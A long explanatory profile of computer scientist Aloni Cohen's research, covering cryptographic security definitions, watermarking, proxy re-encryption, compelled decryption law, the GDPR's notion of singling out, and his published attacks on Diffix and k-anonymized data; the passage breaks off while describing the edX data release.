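# Aloni Cohen: from cryptography at MIT to computer science and law at the University of Chicago

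## Training as a cryptographer at MIT, to 2019

Aloni Cohen is a computer scientist who writes mathematical definitions of legal concepts, such as anonymity or the right not to incriminate oneself, and proves what follows from them. He teaches at the University of Chicago, where he holds an assistant professorship in computer science and data science. He calls the results he seeks "legal theorems", which the university's 2026 announcement, *Aloni Cohen named Sloan Research Fellow*, explains as mathematical results with concrete legal consequences. He trained in the theory of cryptography, and much of his approach to law comes from that training.

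Cohen comes from California and studied at the University of California, Berkeley. His doctoral adviser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for basing cryptography on exact definitions and proofs. The US National Science Foundation gave him a graduate fellowship in 2014, and Facebook gave him another in 2018, his sixth year as a doctoral student. At the time, Facebook's *Aloni Cohen* described his interests as the theory of cryptography and privacy and, "increasingly, their legal implications". From 2018 to 2020 he was also an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, according to Harvard University's *Aloni Cohen*. He finished his PhD in 2019 and took a postdoctoral post at Boston University, shared between its computing institute and its law school. He moved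 to Chicago in January 2022.

### Games against an attacker

A security definition is a precise statement of what an attacker may see and do, and what the attacker must not achieve. Cryptographers usually write it as a game between the attacker and a referee, called the "challenger". In the basic game for ordinary public-key encryption, the challenger generates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, such as "sell" and "hold". The challenger flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext (the scrambled message). The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted.

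An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing time can beat one half by more than a negligible margin. Cryptographers call this security under chosen-plaintext attacks, or CPA security. A scheme that always turns "sell" into the same ciphertext fails this test, however hard the mathematics underneath it, because the attacker can encrypt "sell" with the public key, compare the two ciphertexts and win every time. Someone eavesdropping on a stockbroker could use the same method to recognize an order to sell.

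Let λ be the security parameter, roughly the length of the key in bits. A probability is "negligible" if, as λ grows, it eventually drops below 1/λ^c for every fixed power c. The chance of guessing a random key, 2^−λ, is negligible. For a 128-bit key, making a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would give about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. A chance of 1/λ^10 is not negligible, since an attacker could try λ^10 times, which theorists still count as feasible.

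A security proof shows that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. The proof covers only attackers who stay within the game. If a real attacker can do something the game leaves out, the system can break even though the theorem is still true.

### Three terms from data privacy

Publishing data about people is a harder case to define, because the recipient is supposed to learn something. Suppose a hospital wants to release patient records for research. It strips out the names but leaves postcode, age and sex. Those three together form a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that someone could match with outside data, such as a voter roll, to find out whose record it is. A common response is k-anonymity, a rule for releasing data under which each record looks the same as at least k−1 others on the chosen attributes. The hospital reaches it by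 coarsening the values, as in this invented example with k = 3:

| Original record | Released record |
|---|---|
| 60615, age 34, female, asthma | 606xx, age 30–39, female, asthma |
| 60637, age 38, female, diabetes | 606xx, age 30–39, female, diabetes |
| 60619, age 31, female, migraine | 606xx, age 30–39, female, migraine |

A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old woman in postcode 60615 was a patient could pick out her row on the left. On the right, three rows match that description. But k-anonymity is a rule about how the finished table looks. It does not specify an attacker or limit what an attacker might know, so it is not a security definition in the cryptographer's sense.

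Differential privacy is closer to one. It is a property of an algorithm whose output distribution barely changes when one person's data is added or removed. In symbols, an algorithm M has it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If a hospital publishes its exact number of diabetic patients every day, and the figure goes from 41 to 42 on the day a known person arrives, everyone learns that person's diagnosis. If the hospital instead adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and sets ε to 0.1, then no published figure is more than about 1.105 times as likely with that person in the data as without. This guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, but the noise makes the count less accurate.

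### Watermarking programs

Cohen's early papers at MIT were about pseudorandom functions, which depend on a secret key and whose outputs no efficient observer can distinguish from random numbers. In *Aggregate Pseudorandom Functions and Connections to Learning*, Cohen, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2015) built versions that can also compute properties of enormous sets of outputs at once, such as their sum. They then used extended pseudorandom functions to prove limits on machine learning, since no efficient learner can predict, from examples, a function whose values look random. Cohen's master's thesis, *Pseudorandom functions with structure*, which Goldwasser supervised, had been on the same subject.

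Pseudorandom functions were also the main test case for his work on watermarks, which became the first topic of his doctoral thesis. A watermark is a hidden mark in a program or text that a key holder can detect and that is hard to remove. A television company might put a customer's number into each copy of its decryption software so that it can trace a pirated copy to whoever leaked it. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, presented at the theory conference STOC in 2016, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues sought a scheme that could withstand any attack on the marked program. Earlier schemes had relied on the assumption that the pirate would tamper only in certain ways.

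The scheme's marking algorithm takes a secret key and a program and returns a marked program that does the same job. Its extraction algorithm takes a suspect program and returns the mark, or reports that there is none. In Cohen and colleagues' version, the extraction key is public, so anyone can check a program for a mark. The security requirement, called unremovability, is also defined as a game. The attacker receives a marked program, may ask for marks on other programs they choose, and may rewrite the marked one in any way. The attacker wins by producing a program in which the extraction algorithm no longer finds the mark but which still gives correct answers on even a small fraction of inputs.

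Whether watermarking is possible depends on what "does the same job" means. Boaz Barak and colleagues had shown in 2001 that if the marked program must agree with the original on every input, watermarking is impossible, provided that a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This tool scrambles code so that, given two programs of the same size and identical behaviour, nobody can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. A pirate could use it to scramble the marked program, which would remove the mark and leave the program working perfectly. Extraction finds no mark in a scrambled copy of the unmarked program, because nobody put one there. It must also find none in a scrambled copy of the marked program, because otherwise extraction could be used to tell the two copies apart.

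The argument assumes that the marked program behaves identically to the original, and Cohen and colleagues allowed a very small difference. Their marked program returns planted answers on a sparse, hidden set of inputs, which an ordinary user encounters with negligible probability. Anyone can use the public key to generate such inputs, run a suspect program on them and read the mark from its answers, but a pirate cannot write code that recognises these inputs. A pirate can therefore remove the mark only by spoiling so many answers that the program becomes worthless. The construction itself uses indistinguishability obfuscation, the same tool that rules out exact watermarks.

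Not every program can be watermarked. If an attacker can work out what a program computes by trying it on enough inputs, the attacker can write an unmarked copy from scratch. Pseudorandom functions, decryption and digital signing resist this kind of learning, which is why the positive results concern them. Eight years later, in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, Liu and Zhandry (2024) observed that provably secure schemes still seemed limited to cryptographic programs, each with its own ad hoc construction. At Chicago, Cohen returned to watermarking, this time for the output of language models.

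A shorter part of the thesis deals with updating. *Cryptography with Updates*, by Ananth, Cohen and Jain, addresses the problem that nobody can modify a circuit (a program written out as logic gates) once a cryptographic system has compiled it into protected form. For example, an organisation cannot adjust the access rules built into an employee's decryption key when that employee changes jobs. They constructed compilers that allow such changes through a short encoded update, whose size depends on the difference between the old and new circuits rather than on the size of the whole circuit.

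### What about Bob?

In the part of his thesis on proxy re-encryption, Cohen found fault with a definition that other cryptographers were using. In proxy re-encryption, Alice has encrypted data that only her secret key opens, and she wants a proxy, Polly, to forward some of it to Bob without being able to read it. Alice uses her secret key and Bob's public key to make a re-encryption key, which she gives to Polly. Polly uses this key to convert a ciphertext meant for Alice into one that Bob can open. Polly might be a mail server that forwards encrypted messages while Alice is away, or a hospital system that passes records to an emergency doctor.

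For years cryptographers judged many proxy re-encryption schemes by an adapted form of CPA security. This definition uses a game with many users, some honest and some corrupted, and the attacker holds the corrupted users' secret keys. The attacker may see re-encryptions between honest users and between corrupted users, but not from an honest user to a corrupted one. Otherwise the attacker could convert the challenge ciphertext into one for a corrupted user, decrypt it and win against any scheme. But proxy re-encryption exists for cases where an honest Alice sends to a curious Bob, and the ban excludes all such cases from the game.

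Cohen (2017) showed the gap in *What about Bob?*, which appeared at the PKC conference in 2019, using a scheme that nobody would want to use. The re-encryption key from Alice to Bob is Alice's own secret key, encrypted under Bob's public key. To re-encrypt a message, Polly attaches this key to the original ciphertext. Bob decrypts Alice's secret key and uses it to read the message. The scheme works, but after a single forwarded message, Bob can read everything Alice has ever encrypted.

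Yet the scheme is provably CPA secure, even though Bob has the key. The proof assumes an encryption method that stays secure when people encrypt secret keys under one another's public keys, even in a circle. In the CPA game, every re-encryption key that could matter is an encryption of one honest user's secret key under another honest user's public key. The attacker cannot decrypt any of these or tell them apart from encryptions of zeros. Anyone who beat the scheme in this game could therefore break the underlying encryption with half the advantage.

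Cohen also showed that an existing, seriously proposed construction had the same kind of weakness, which answered the possible objection that the first scheme was contrived and that no sensible designer would build it. The existing construction was one of a family of schemes that hide the secret key in systems of linear equations with small random errors added. Cryptographers believe such equations are very hard to solve, but without the errors, ordinary algebra is enough. In these schemes, the error in Alice's original ciphertext carried over into the re-encrypted one. Just by following the protocol and looking closely at what he received, Bob could recover the error, subtract it and solve the equations to obtain Alice's key.

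Cohen's replacement is security under honest re-encryption attacks, or HRA security. The attacker may now ask for re-encryptions from honest users to corrupted ones if the ciphertext was honestly produced and is neither the challenge nor a re-encryption of it. The first condition keeps the definition at the level of CPA security, which also doesn't cover malformed ciphertexts. The second stops the attacker from winning trivially. The new definition correctly rejects the stapling scheme, which the attacker can break with one request.

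Cohen identified a property that makes a CPA-secure scheme HRA-secure as well. Roughly, someone who knows the message and Bob's secret key, but neither Alice's secret key nor the re-encryption key, must be able to produce a ciphertext that looks just like the one Polly sends. Because Bob could have produced such a ciphertext himself, he learns nothing about Alice's key from receiving it. Two existing schemes already had the property. Cohen took this as a sign that designers had been pursuing the right goal but had defined it wrongly.

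Another group, Derler, Krenn and colleagues, found the same flaw at about the same time and proposed a different fix. In their definition, the attacker can have any ciphertext re-encrypted, even a malformed one, but only before seeing the challenge. Cohen proved that neither definition implies the other. To show that HRA security does not imply the rival definition, one can alter an HRA-secure scheme so that Polly's algorithm returns the re-encryption key when it receives a special symbol that is not a valid ciphertext. Honest use never triggers this, so the scheme remains HRA-secure but fails the rival definition. Cohen prefers HRA because a real Bob keeps receiving messages after the one Alice wants to keep from him, and the rival definition does not cover re-encryptions after the challenge. That seems right for the mail server, but HRA security gives no guarantee if Bob can send Polly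 malformed ciphertexts, and a system exposed to that needs a stronger definition.

Researchers still use the definition. In 2025 Cohen, Cousins and colleagues, in *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security*, returned to the equation-based (or "lattice") schemes and made them meet it efficiently. They used noise flooding, in which Polly adds fresh random error large enough to hide what is left of Alice's. Because too little error leaves Alice exposed and too much makes the ciphertexts big and slow, the team worked out much tighter estimates of how much is needed. A single re-encryption took about 2 milliseconds on a desktop computer. In a chain of 13, the first took 103 milliseconds and the last 32. They also described an attack on a 2019 scheme whose designers had claimed HRA security without flooding. Cohen and colleagues call HRA security "now the standard"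 in the field. This is partly an assessment of Cohen's own work, but others also design schemes to meet the definition. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Hop HRA-Secure Owner-Encrypted Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption*, took it as given and looked for a more efficient way to satisfy it.

### A habit that carries over

Cohen's "What About Bob?" replaced a definition that specialists accepted with one that ruled out an obvious failure the old one permitted. The watermarking work instead began with a requirement so strict that nothing could satisfy it, and loosened it by an amount no user would notice. In both cases the existing proofs were sound, but the definitions of what they had to prove needed fixing.

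Cohen told the University of Chicago in 2026 that he begins with a legal question and looks for a mathematical problem to map it onto. "That mapping is the hard part," he said. He had begun this work before leaving MIT. The first half of his thesis, *New guarantees for cryptographic circuits and data anonymization* (Cohen, 2019), covers watermarks, updates and proxies, and the second half covers what European data protection law requires of data that someone calls anonymous.

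## The turn to law: compelled decryption and anonymity under the GDPR

While still a student at MIT, Cohen wrote a law review article with Sunoo Park, a fellow cryptographer there, about when US authorities may force a suspect to unlock an encrypted device. *Compelled Decryption and the Fifth Amendment* (Cohen and Park, 2018), published in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, argued that the answer can depend on technical details that judges had taken for granted.

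### What an act can admit

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling anyone to be "a witness against himself" in a criminal case. Courts apply it only to acts that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial. An act is testimonial, roughly, if it discloses the contents of a person's mind. Answering questions is testimonial, but giving blood or fingerprints is not. Files that a suspect wrote freely are also unprotected, because nobody compelled the suspect to write them.

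Handing something over can also be testimony. In Fisher v. United States (1976), the Supreme Court recognised that people who obey a subpoena for documents tacitly admit that the documents exist, are in their possession and are the ones described in the subpoena. Without some limit, this act-of-production doctrine would let suspects resist almost any subpoena. Under the foregone conclusion doctrine, a compelled act is not protected testimony if the government learns nothing new from it. In Fisher the government already knew that the tax papers existed and where they were, so the taxpayer's compliance added "little or nothing to the sum total of the Government's information".

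The wording of an order can determine how much a person admits by obeying it. In 1988 the Court let prosecutors make a man sign a letter telling any bank where he "may have" an account to disclose his records, because he could sign it without admitting that he had one. In the lecture *Compelled Decryption and the Fifth Amendment*, Cohen (2019) contrasted this letter with a hypothetical one addressed to Wells Fargo, which the man could not have signed without admitting that he banked there.

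### Four ways to help decrypt

Cohen and Park sorted the existing cases into four patterns, according to what the government had ordered the suspect to do.

| Order | Example | What obeying implicitly admits | Can the government compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the password | US v. Kirschner (2010) | Stating the password is already testimony | No |
| Use a fingerprint | Virginia v. Baust (2014) | Nothing, in that court's view | Yes |
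| Produce the decrypted files | US v. Doe (2012), US v. Fricosu (2012) | The files exist, and the suspect controls them and can decrypt them | No in Doe, yes in Fricosu |
| Enter the password | Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt (2014) | The suspect controls the computer, knows it is encrypted and knows the key | Yes in Gelfgatt |

The courts ruled differently in *Doe* and *Fricosu* because the government knew more in *Fricosu*. In *Doe*, it could not show that the drives held any files or that Doe could open them. In *Fricosu*, it showed that the laptop belonged to Fricosu, or that she was its main user, and that she could get at its contents. Gelfgatt had told the police that he could decrypt his computers. Prosecutors also have to show less for an order to enter a password than for an order to produce files, because they need not show that any particular file exists. Since they choose which order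 to seek, and can change it as a case develops, they have good reason to prefer an order to enter a password.

Cohen acknowledged that these patterns simplify a messy body of law. *The Privilege Against Cellphone Incrimination* reports that some courts let the government compel decryption as long as the suspect never reveals the passcode, while others refuse even when a fingerprint serves as the passcode. In *Opening Pandora's Phone*, Ormsbee (2025) still treated compelled biometric unlocking as an open problem.

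### A drive with two passwords

Cohen and Park then tested the case law with "technological hypotheticals". For each one, they took an assumption about encryption from a court's reasoning and asked what would happen if the technology worked differently. One assumption is that if decryption seems to succeed, the output must be the real data. A Florida court relied on it in State v. Stahl, reasoning that opening the phone proves that a passcode is authentic.

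Deniable encryption breaks this assumption. A suspect sets two passwords on one encrypted drive, one that opens the incriminating files and one that opens a harmless set. An observer cannot tell which set is the real one. The program VeraCrypt already offered this when Cohen and Park were writing. A suspect who enters a password on such a drive also implicitly vouches that the password is the real one, and the government has no independent way to check. So authenticity is no longer a foregone conclusion, although the order and the suspect's visible behaviour are the same as before.

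The court in Gelfgatt forbade the defendant to enter a fake password, but that does not help anyone detect one. Prosecutors could try to prove that the drive has no second password, or prove that it does and demand both. Against a sophisticated suspect, they might need to know something specific about the hidden files, and they would then lose much of the advantage of asking for a password instead of files.

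The law professor Orin Kerr proposed a much simpler test in *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2019). He argued that entering a password implies only one statement, "I know the password", and that if the government can prove that independently, the Fifth Amendment is no obstacle. The test is easy to apply to an ordinary phone, and judges don't have to ask what files the phone might contain. Deniable encryption is harder, because proof that a suspect knows the real password does not show that the suspect entered that one. Cohen and Park's approach can deal with such cases, but it requires technical expertise in every case, and its precedents may not survive a change in default settings. Cohen later tried to turn the doctrine into a formal definition.

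### Reconstructing a bank's loans

Cohen did most of his work on data protection with Kobbi Nissim, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and one of the four inventors of differential privacy. In 2003 Nissim and Irit Dinur proved that if a database answers enough questions accurately enough, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of it, even if every answer includes some random error. Companies could dismiss this result as theoretical because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. The UK regulator, in guidance on similar earlier language, had assumed an intruder with no specialist expertise.

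In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) attacked Diffix, a commercial product made by the company Aircloak. Diffix let analysts ask an unlimited number of counting questions about a sensitive database and added noise to each answer. Aircloak advertised it as GDPR-compliant and offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status.

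The attack needs counts for many random subsets of clients. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query, so listing the members of a subset would have made the answer useless. Cohen and Nissim instead multiplied each client number by a prime, raised it to a fractional power and selected clients by whether one digit of the result was divisible by 2 or 5. This let them select sufficiently random subsets with a very short query.

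They asked 3,500 such questions about a range of clients. Let a_q be the noisy answer for subset q, and let x_i be 1 if client i's loan has the status and 0 if not. A linear program, a standard optimization method, then found values x_i between 0 and 1 that minimised the total disagreement with the answers,

Σ_q | a_q − Σ_{i in q} x_i |,

and Cohen and Nissim rounded each value to 0 or 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, enough to hide one person in one answer. But each client appeared in roughly 1,200 answers, and only the true data fitted them all well. In four ranges, with 73 to 142 clients each, the reconstruction made no mistakes.

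The attack's least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows the client numbers. In a simulation, though, the same method also found 11 of the 12 numbers in use among 100 possible ones, with no false positives. Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of the system, credits Cohen and Nissim with a successful attack on an earlier version and considers a variant of that attack against the new design.

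### Isolation, and 365 birthdays

Breaking Diffix showed that one product was unsafe, but not what the law requires of other products. To determine that, Cohen and Nissim needed a definition. They posted their paper in 2019, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2020.

The GDPR places no restrictions on anonymous data, so its scope depends on what counts as anonymous. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that accompany its articles, deciding whether a person is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The regulation mentions singling out nowhere else and never defines it. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, therefore turned to opinions from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, in which singling someone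 out means narrowing a group down to that one person. A description such as "the man wearing a black suit" may be enough, even without a name.

The obvious way to formalise this is isolation. An attacker sees the released data and produces a description, which isolates someone if it fits exactly one row of the original data. No release can meet a security standard that requires isolation to be very unlikely, because an attacker can often isolate someone without looking at any data.

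Take 365 people chosen at random, and ignore leap years and seasonal patterns in births. An attacker who has seen nothing guesses "born on March 15th". The chance that exactly one person fits is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

The same method works for a group of any size n, with a description that fits about one person in n. If isolation alone counted as a breach, a breach would occur 37% of the time even when nothing was published.

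Cohen and Nissim therefore compared attackers with a baseline, the success rate of blind guessing. A flat baseline of 37% would be too generous, because a system that published one person's full record 20% of the time would pass despite being plainly unsafe. Similarly, an attacker's description "born on March 15th, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist" might isolate someone 10% of the time, which is below 37% but far too often for such a rare combination.

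The baseline must depend on how specific the description is. Cohen and Nissim measured this by its weight w, the chance that it fits a random member of the population. A blind guess with a description of weight w isolates someone among n people with probability

B(n, w) = n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1).

If one person in 100 million fits the pianist description, the baseline for a group of 365 is about 1 in 274,000. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten must have learned something from the release.

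In the security definition, the data are n independent draws from some population. The attacker sees the release, knows the population's statistics and has unlimited computing power, but has no other information about the people in the data. The attacker wins by producing a description of negligible weight that fits exactly one row. A release method is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can win with more than negligible probability. "Negligible" is defined here in terms of n, the number of people in the data, instead of the length of a key. The full definition also covers descriptions so common that a single match would be surprising, though Cohen and Nissim were unsure what an attacker would gain from them.

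### Which methods pass

Differential privacy passes this test because differentially private algorithms are known to limit overfitting, the mistake of treating a quirk of one sample as a general pattern. A description that fits one person in the data and almost nobody in the population is an example of overfitting. If an attacker uses the output of a differentially private algorithm with parameter ε to choose a description of weight w, the description fits on average at most a fraction e^ε · w of the n people in the data. The chance of isolating someone is therefore at most n · e^ε · w. In the pianist example, with ε = 0.1, this bound is about 4 in a million, barely above the baseline.

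K-anonymity fails because programs that produce k-anonymous tables are designed to keep as much detail as possible. In a table with many columns, the values that a group of k people still share can therefore form an extremely rare description. Suppose three women have the same released values in hundreds of columns, and the table does not give their months of birth. An attacker combines those values with "born between January and April". Each woman has roughly a one-in-three chance of fitting this description, so exactly one fits about 44% of the time. For larger groups, the figure falls towards 37% but never below it. The baseline for such a rare description is practically zero.

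The theorem behind this example holds if the original data vary enough and the program usually leaves a group with a rare description. A table with three coarse columns may not meet the second condition. Some programs reveal more than the theorem implies. For example, a program that sorts the records and publishes the smallest and largest in each group as a range reveals two people's exact records.

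Predicate singling out also has a weakness: releases that are secure separately can be unsafe together. A single exact count is secure, because it has only n + 1 possible values and an attacker could guess it. But an attacker can start with a description that fits about one person in n, such as the March birthday, and ask how many people fit it and are vegan, then how many fit it and speak Dutch, and so on. Whenever the birthday fits exactly one person, every answer is 0 or 1, and together the answers reveal that person's record. Slightly more than log n questions are enough. Hiding small counts, a common precaution, does not help, because the attacker can rewrite each question so that about half the data set matches. Cohen and Nissim also built a second example, which they admitted was less natural, in which one release publishes a secret key derived from part of the data and the other publishes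 a person's record encrypted under that key.

### Why a necessary condition is enough

The Working Party's 2014 opinion on anonymization had reached nearly the opposite conclusions. It said that singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity and "may not" be one with differential privacy. Cohen drew a practical lesson in MIT CSAIL's *Not all privacy apps are created equal*, calling many claims by "anonymity-as-a-service" companies "suspect".

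One can use a mathematical definition to contradict a regulator only by tying it to the law. Cohen and Nissim tie theirs to Recital 26, under which data that allow singling out are not anonymous. A method said to anonymize any data against any attacker must at least work on random samples against an attacker with no inside information, and predicate singling out tests only that easy case. A method that fails the test therefore fails the legal requirement, though one that passes may still be unsafe for other reasons. This argument has the form of what Cohen later called a legal theorem. The mathematics need not capture everything the law means by anonymity, as long as what it captures is part of the legal requirement.

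This also explains which modelling choices need defending. Assuming random data and an uninformed attacker makes the test easier to pass, so it cannot make the verdict on k-anonymity unfair. The verdict also doesn't rely on the attacker's unlimited computing power, since the attack is efficient and works without knowledge of the population. But making the baseline depend on weight makes the test harder to pass, and Cohen and Nissim defended that choice with the example of the system that publishes a whole record 20% of the time, which any sensible rule should reject.

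Critics can still attack the link to the law. Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2016) argued that the Working Party's three criteria (singling out, linkability and inference) were neither necessary nor effective for judging anonymization. Their objection is a reason to change the criteria, but it carries less weight against a legal argument, because singling out appears in the text of the GDPR. Critics could also insist that the Working Party's approval of k-anonymity is part of what "singling out" means. Cohen and Nissim replied that the approval had no mathematical analysis behind it, and that defining privacy as whatever a favoured technique provides had worked badly in law before.

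A harder objection is that a description like "these hundreds of traits, and born between January and April" is an odd way to identify anyone, and the attacker cannot tell whether it has worked. A court might doubt that this is a means "reasonably likely to be used". Cohen and Nissim read the guidance as covering any description, simple or complex, and pointed out that isolating a record can be a step towards linking it to outside information. They also accepted that the same text could be formalised in other ways. The disagreement is partly one of temperament. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, describe a long-running debate between "formalists", who want guarantees that hold in almost any context, and "pragmatists", who judge a release by its setting and also rely on contracts and access controls. Cohen's definition is clearly formalist, and his later attacks on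 k-anonymized data gave the pragmatists more concrete evidence to consider.

### From one definition to tests for regulations

Cohen and Nissim, with Micah Altman and Alexandra Wood, presented the argument to lawyers in a Boston University law journal. Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) traced the meaning of singling out through the GDPR and its guidance, argued that isolation only partly captures it, and proposed predicate singling out as a refinement.

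In *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) moved from testing techniques to testing rules. They modelled a regulation as the set of data-processing methods whose results it allows people to release. Some requirements on this set are hard to dispute. It must exclude a method that publishes the data unchanged, and it must include one that always outputs "0". If it includes a method, it must also include that method followed by any further processing of its output. Other requirements come from six principles the group had set out earlier, such as judging a release by how much one person's inclusion changes it.

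The Working Party's criteria were too broad. A ban on isolation would forbid even a method that always outputs "0", because an attacker would still have a 37% chance of isolating someone by guessing. On a strict reading of "inference", a study linking smoking to lung cancer would disclose personal information about every smoker, including those who took no part in it.

Linkability failed in a stranger way. Suppose someone takes a table of Members of the European Parliament with their nationality and COVID status, sorts it by name, and then replaces the names with numbers. Anyone with a list of members could put the names back. Now suppose that, before replacing the names, they randomly shuffle the records that share a nationality and a status. The published table is always exactly the same, because those records are identical without the names, even though the shuffle seems to break the link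 between records and people. A rule that allows one procedure and forbids the other is therefore not based on what the table reveals.

Cohen and colleagues applied the same tests to predicate singling out, which failed two of them. Releases that are each secure can be unsafe when combined, and a secure method can publish a few facts about everyone if the facts are not too specific. Differential privacy passed every test, but the tests are not fully independent of it, because the principle about one person's inclusion is already close to its definition.

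European authorities have not agreed on a standard this strict. Cohen and colleagues noted that the French regulator asked for identification to be impossible in practice by any means whatsoever, while draft British guidance let companies consider how likely anyone was to try. The EU's Court of Justice has moved towards judging identifiability from the position of whoever holds the data. In September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, it held that records with codes in place of names are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. That ruling is much more useful to a company that shares data with one partner under contract than to one that publishes a k-anonymous table, since some readers of a public table will have the skill and outside information to attack it.

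## Boston University: working between computer science and a law school

At Boston University, Cohen held a joint post at the Hariri Institute for Computing and the School of Law. His university profile listed his interests as algorithmic fairness, the GDPR, anonymization, the Bill of Rights and encryption. He found several long-term collaborators at the institute's security centre. The cryptographer Ran Canetti directed the centre, and Adam Smith, another of the inventors of differential privacy, was a research fellow. Mayank Varia and his doctoral student Sarah Scheffler were already applying cryptography to the Fifth Amendment. In a March 2021 talk, *Rigorous Foundations for Technology Law and Policy*, Cohen asked how privacy theory could improve policy and how cryptographers could build legal powers into their models of an attacker.

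### Redacting as little as possible

Cohen's main paper from these years, *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), returned to k-anonymity. He had begun the work at MIT, did most of it in Boston and presented it in August 2022 at the USENIX Security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. Security researchers already distrusted k-anonymity, but many policymakers and practitioners did not, and Cohen wrote the paper to answer their arguments.

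When researchers re-identified people in a supposedly anonymous data set, defenders of anonymization replied that no statistical expert had anonymized the data using the procedures in the regulations. They added that such attacks took rare skill, and that the law sets a lower standard than cryptographers do. They also relied on an untested assumption that k-anonymity gives real protection if every column counts as part of the quasi-identifier. This assumption answered the best-known criticism of k-anonymity, that nobody can tell in advance which attributes an attacker can look up.

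Cohen's attack on the assumption starts from the way people use k-anonymity. They want useful data, so they redact only as much as they must. "The fact that that's the minimum might tell you something about what was redacted," he told UChicago CS, his department's news site. His paper gives a small example with k = 3, in which each record holds a postcode, an income and a COVID test result:

| Original record | Released record | A downcoding |
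|---|---|---|
| 91010, $125k, yes | 9101?, $75–150k, ? | 91010, $125–150k, ? |
| 91011, $105k, no | 9101?, $75–150k, ? | 9101?, $100–125k, ? |
| 91012, $80k, no | 9101?, $75–150k, ? | 9101?, $75–150k, ? |
| 20037, $50k, no | 20037, $0–75k, ? | 20037, $0–75k, no |
| 20037, $20k, no | 20037, $0–75k, ? | 20037, $0–75k, ? |
| 20037, $25k, yes | 20037, $0–75k, ? | 20037, $25k, yes |

Downcoding recovers detail that k-anonymization removed, using the released data. The attacker sees only the middle column and tries to produce something like the right-hand column, which is more specific and still true.

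If the people in the last three released rows had all received the same test result, the program could have published it and the rows would still have matched. It published question marks instead, so the group must contain at least one "yes" and at least one "no". That is enough to fill in two of the three results, as in the right-hand column. The other recovered details, such as the $25,000 income, don't follow from this argument and only illustrate what a stronger attack could reveal. With k = 2 the leak is larger, because two matching rows with a redacted yes-or-no answer must contain exactly one of each.

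### What the theorems prove

The example reveals what a group contains, but not which answers belong to the same person. Cohen's theorems show that an attacker can sometimes learn that too. They concern programs that are both hierarchical and minimal. A hierarchical program replaces values with broader ones from a fixed sequence, such as city, country and continent. A minimal program never makes a record broader than necessary, so it would not publish "USA" for a group of records if "California" would keep the table k-anonymous.

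One of his constructions uses numerical data that fall into clusters. When k = 10, nine records out of ten have every value very close to the centre of their cluster. The rest are noisy, and each of their values is equally likely to lie near the centre or far from it. The hierarchy lets the program publish "near the centre", "far from the centre" or only the range of the whole cluster.

About 5% of clusters have exactly ten records, one of them noisy. A minimal program will almost always put the ten records of such a cluster in a group of their own. In a column where the noisy record's value is near the centre, all ten values are near it, and the program publishes "near". In a column where that value is far from the centre, the program has to publish the whole range. The blurred columns are therefore exactly those where the noisy record is far from the centre. The attacker can undo all the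 blurring within the cluster by writing down one record with "far" in those columns and "near" in the rest, and nine records with "near" throughout.

The general theorem is that for any k there are a data distribution and a hierarchy for which every minimal, hierarchical program fails in this way. Except with negligible probability, the attacker correctly refines a constant fraction of the records, each in at least three-eighths of its columns. The number of columns must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of records. The attacker knows k, the hierarchy and the distribution the data came from, but nothing about the individuals. In a second theorem the attacker refines every column of every record, but the data and hierarchy are more artificial.

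When all columns count as quasi-identifiers, as they do here, l-diversity, t-closeness and many other refinements of k-anonymity are equivalent to it, so the results cover them too. The results also strengthen the GDPR argument. Cohen and Nissim's earlier attack failed more often than not, but here the reconstructed noisy records are extremely rare descriptions, and each almost certainly fits exactly one person. This partly answers the objection that predicate singling out is an odd way to identify people, though only for this more structured kind of data. The earlier attack worked on a much wider range of data and programs.

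Cohen had not tried downcoding on real software, and he knew of no available package that guaranteed minimal output. He acknowledged that critics could call his distributions contrived, but replied that even a contrived counterexample proves that k-anonymity depends on an unstated assumption about the data. This is a good answer to anyone who says the technique anonymizes any data, but it doesn't help a hospital find out whether its own table is at risk. Cohen left open whether anyone can test for that.

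### Finding edX students on LinkedIn

The paper's other attack was on real data and did not use downcoding. Harvard and MIT had published records covering 476,532 students and 16 courses from the first year of courses on edX, their online teaching platform. Because US law protects student records, a team that included professors of computer science and statistics first made the data 5-anonymous, with guidance from the universities' lawyers.

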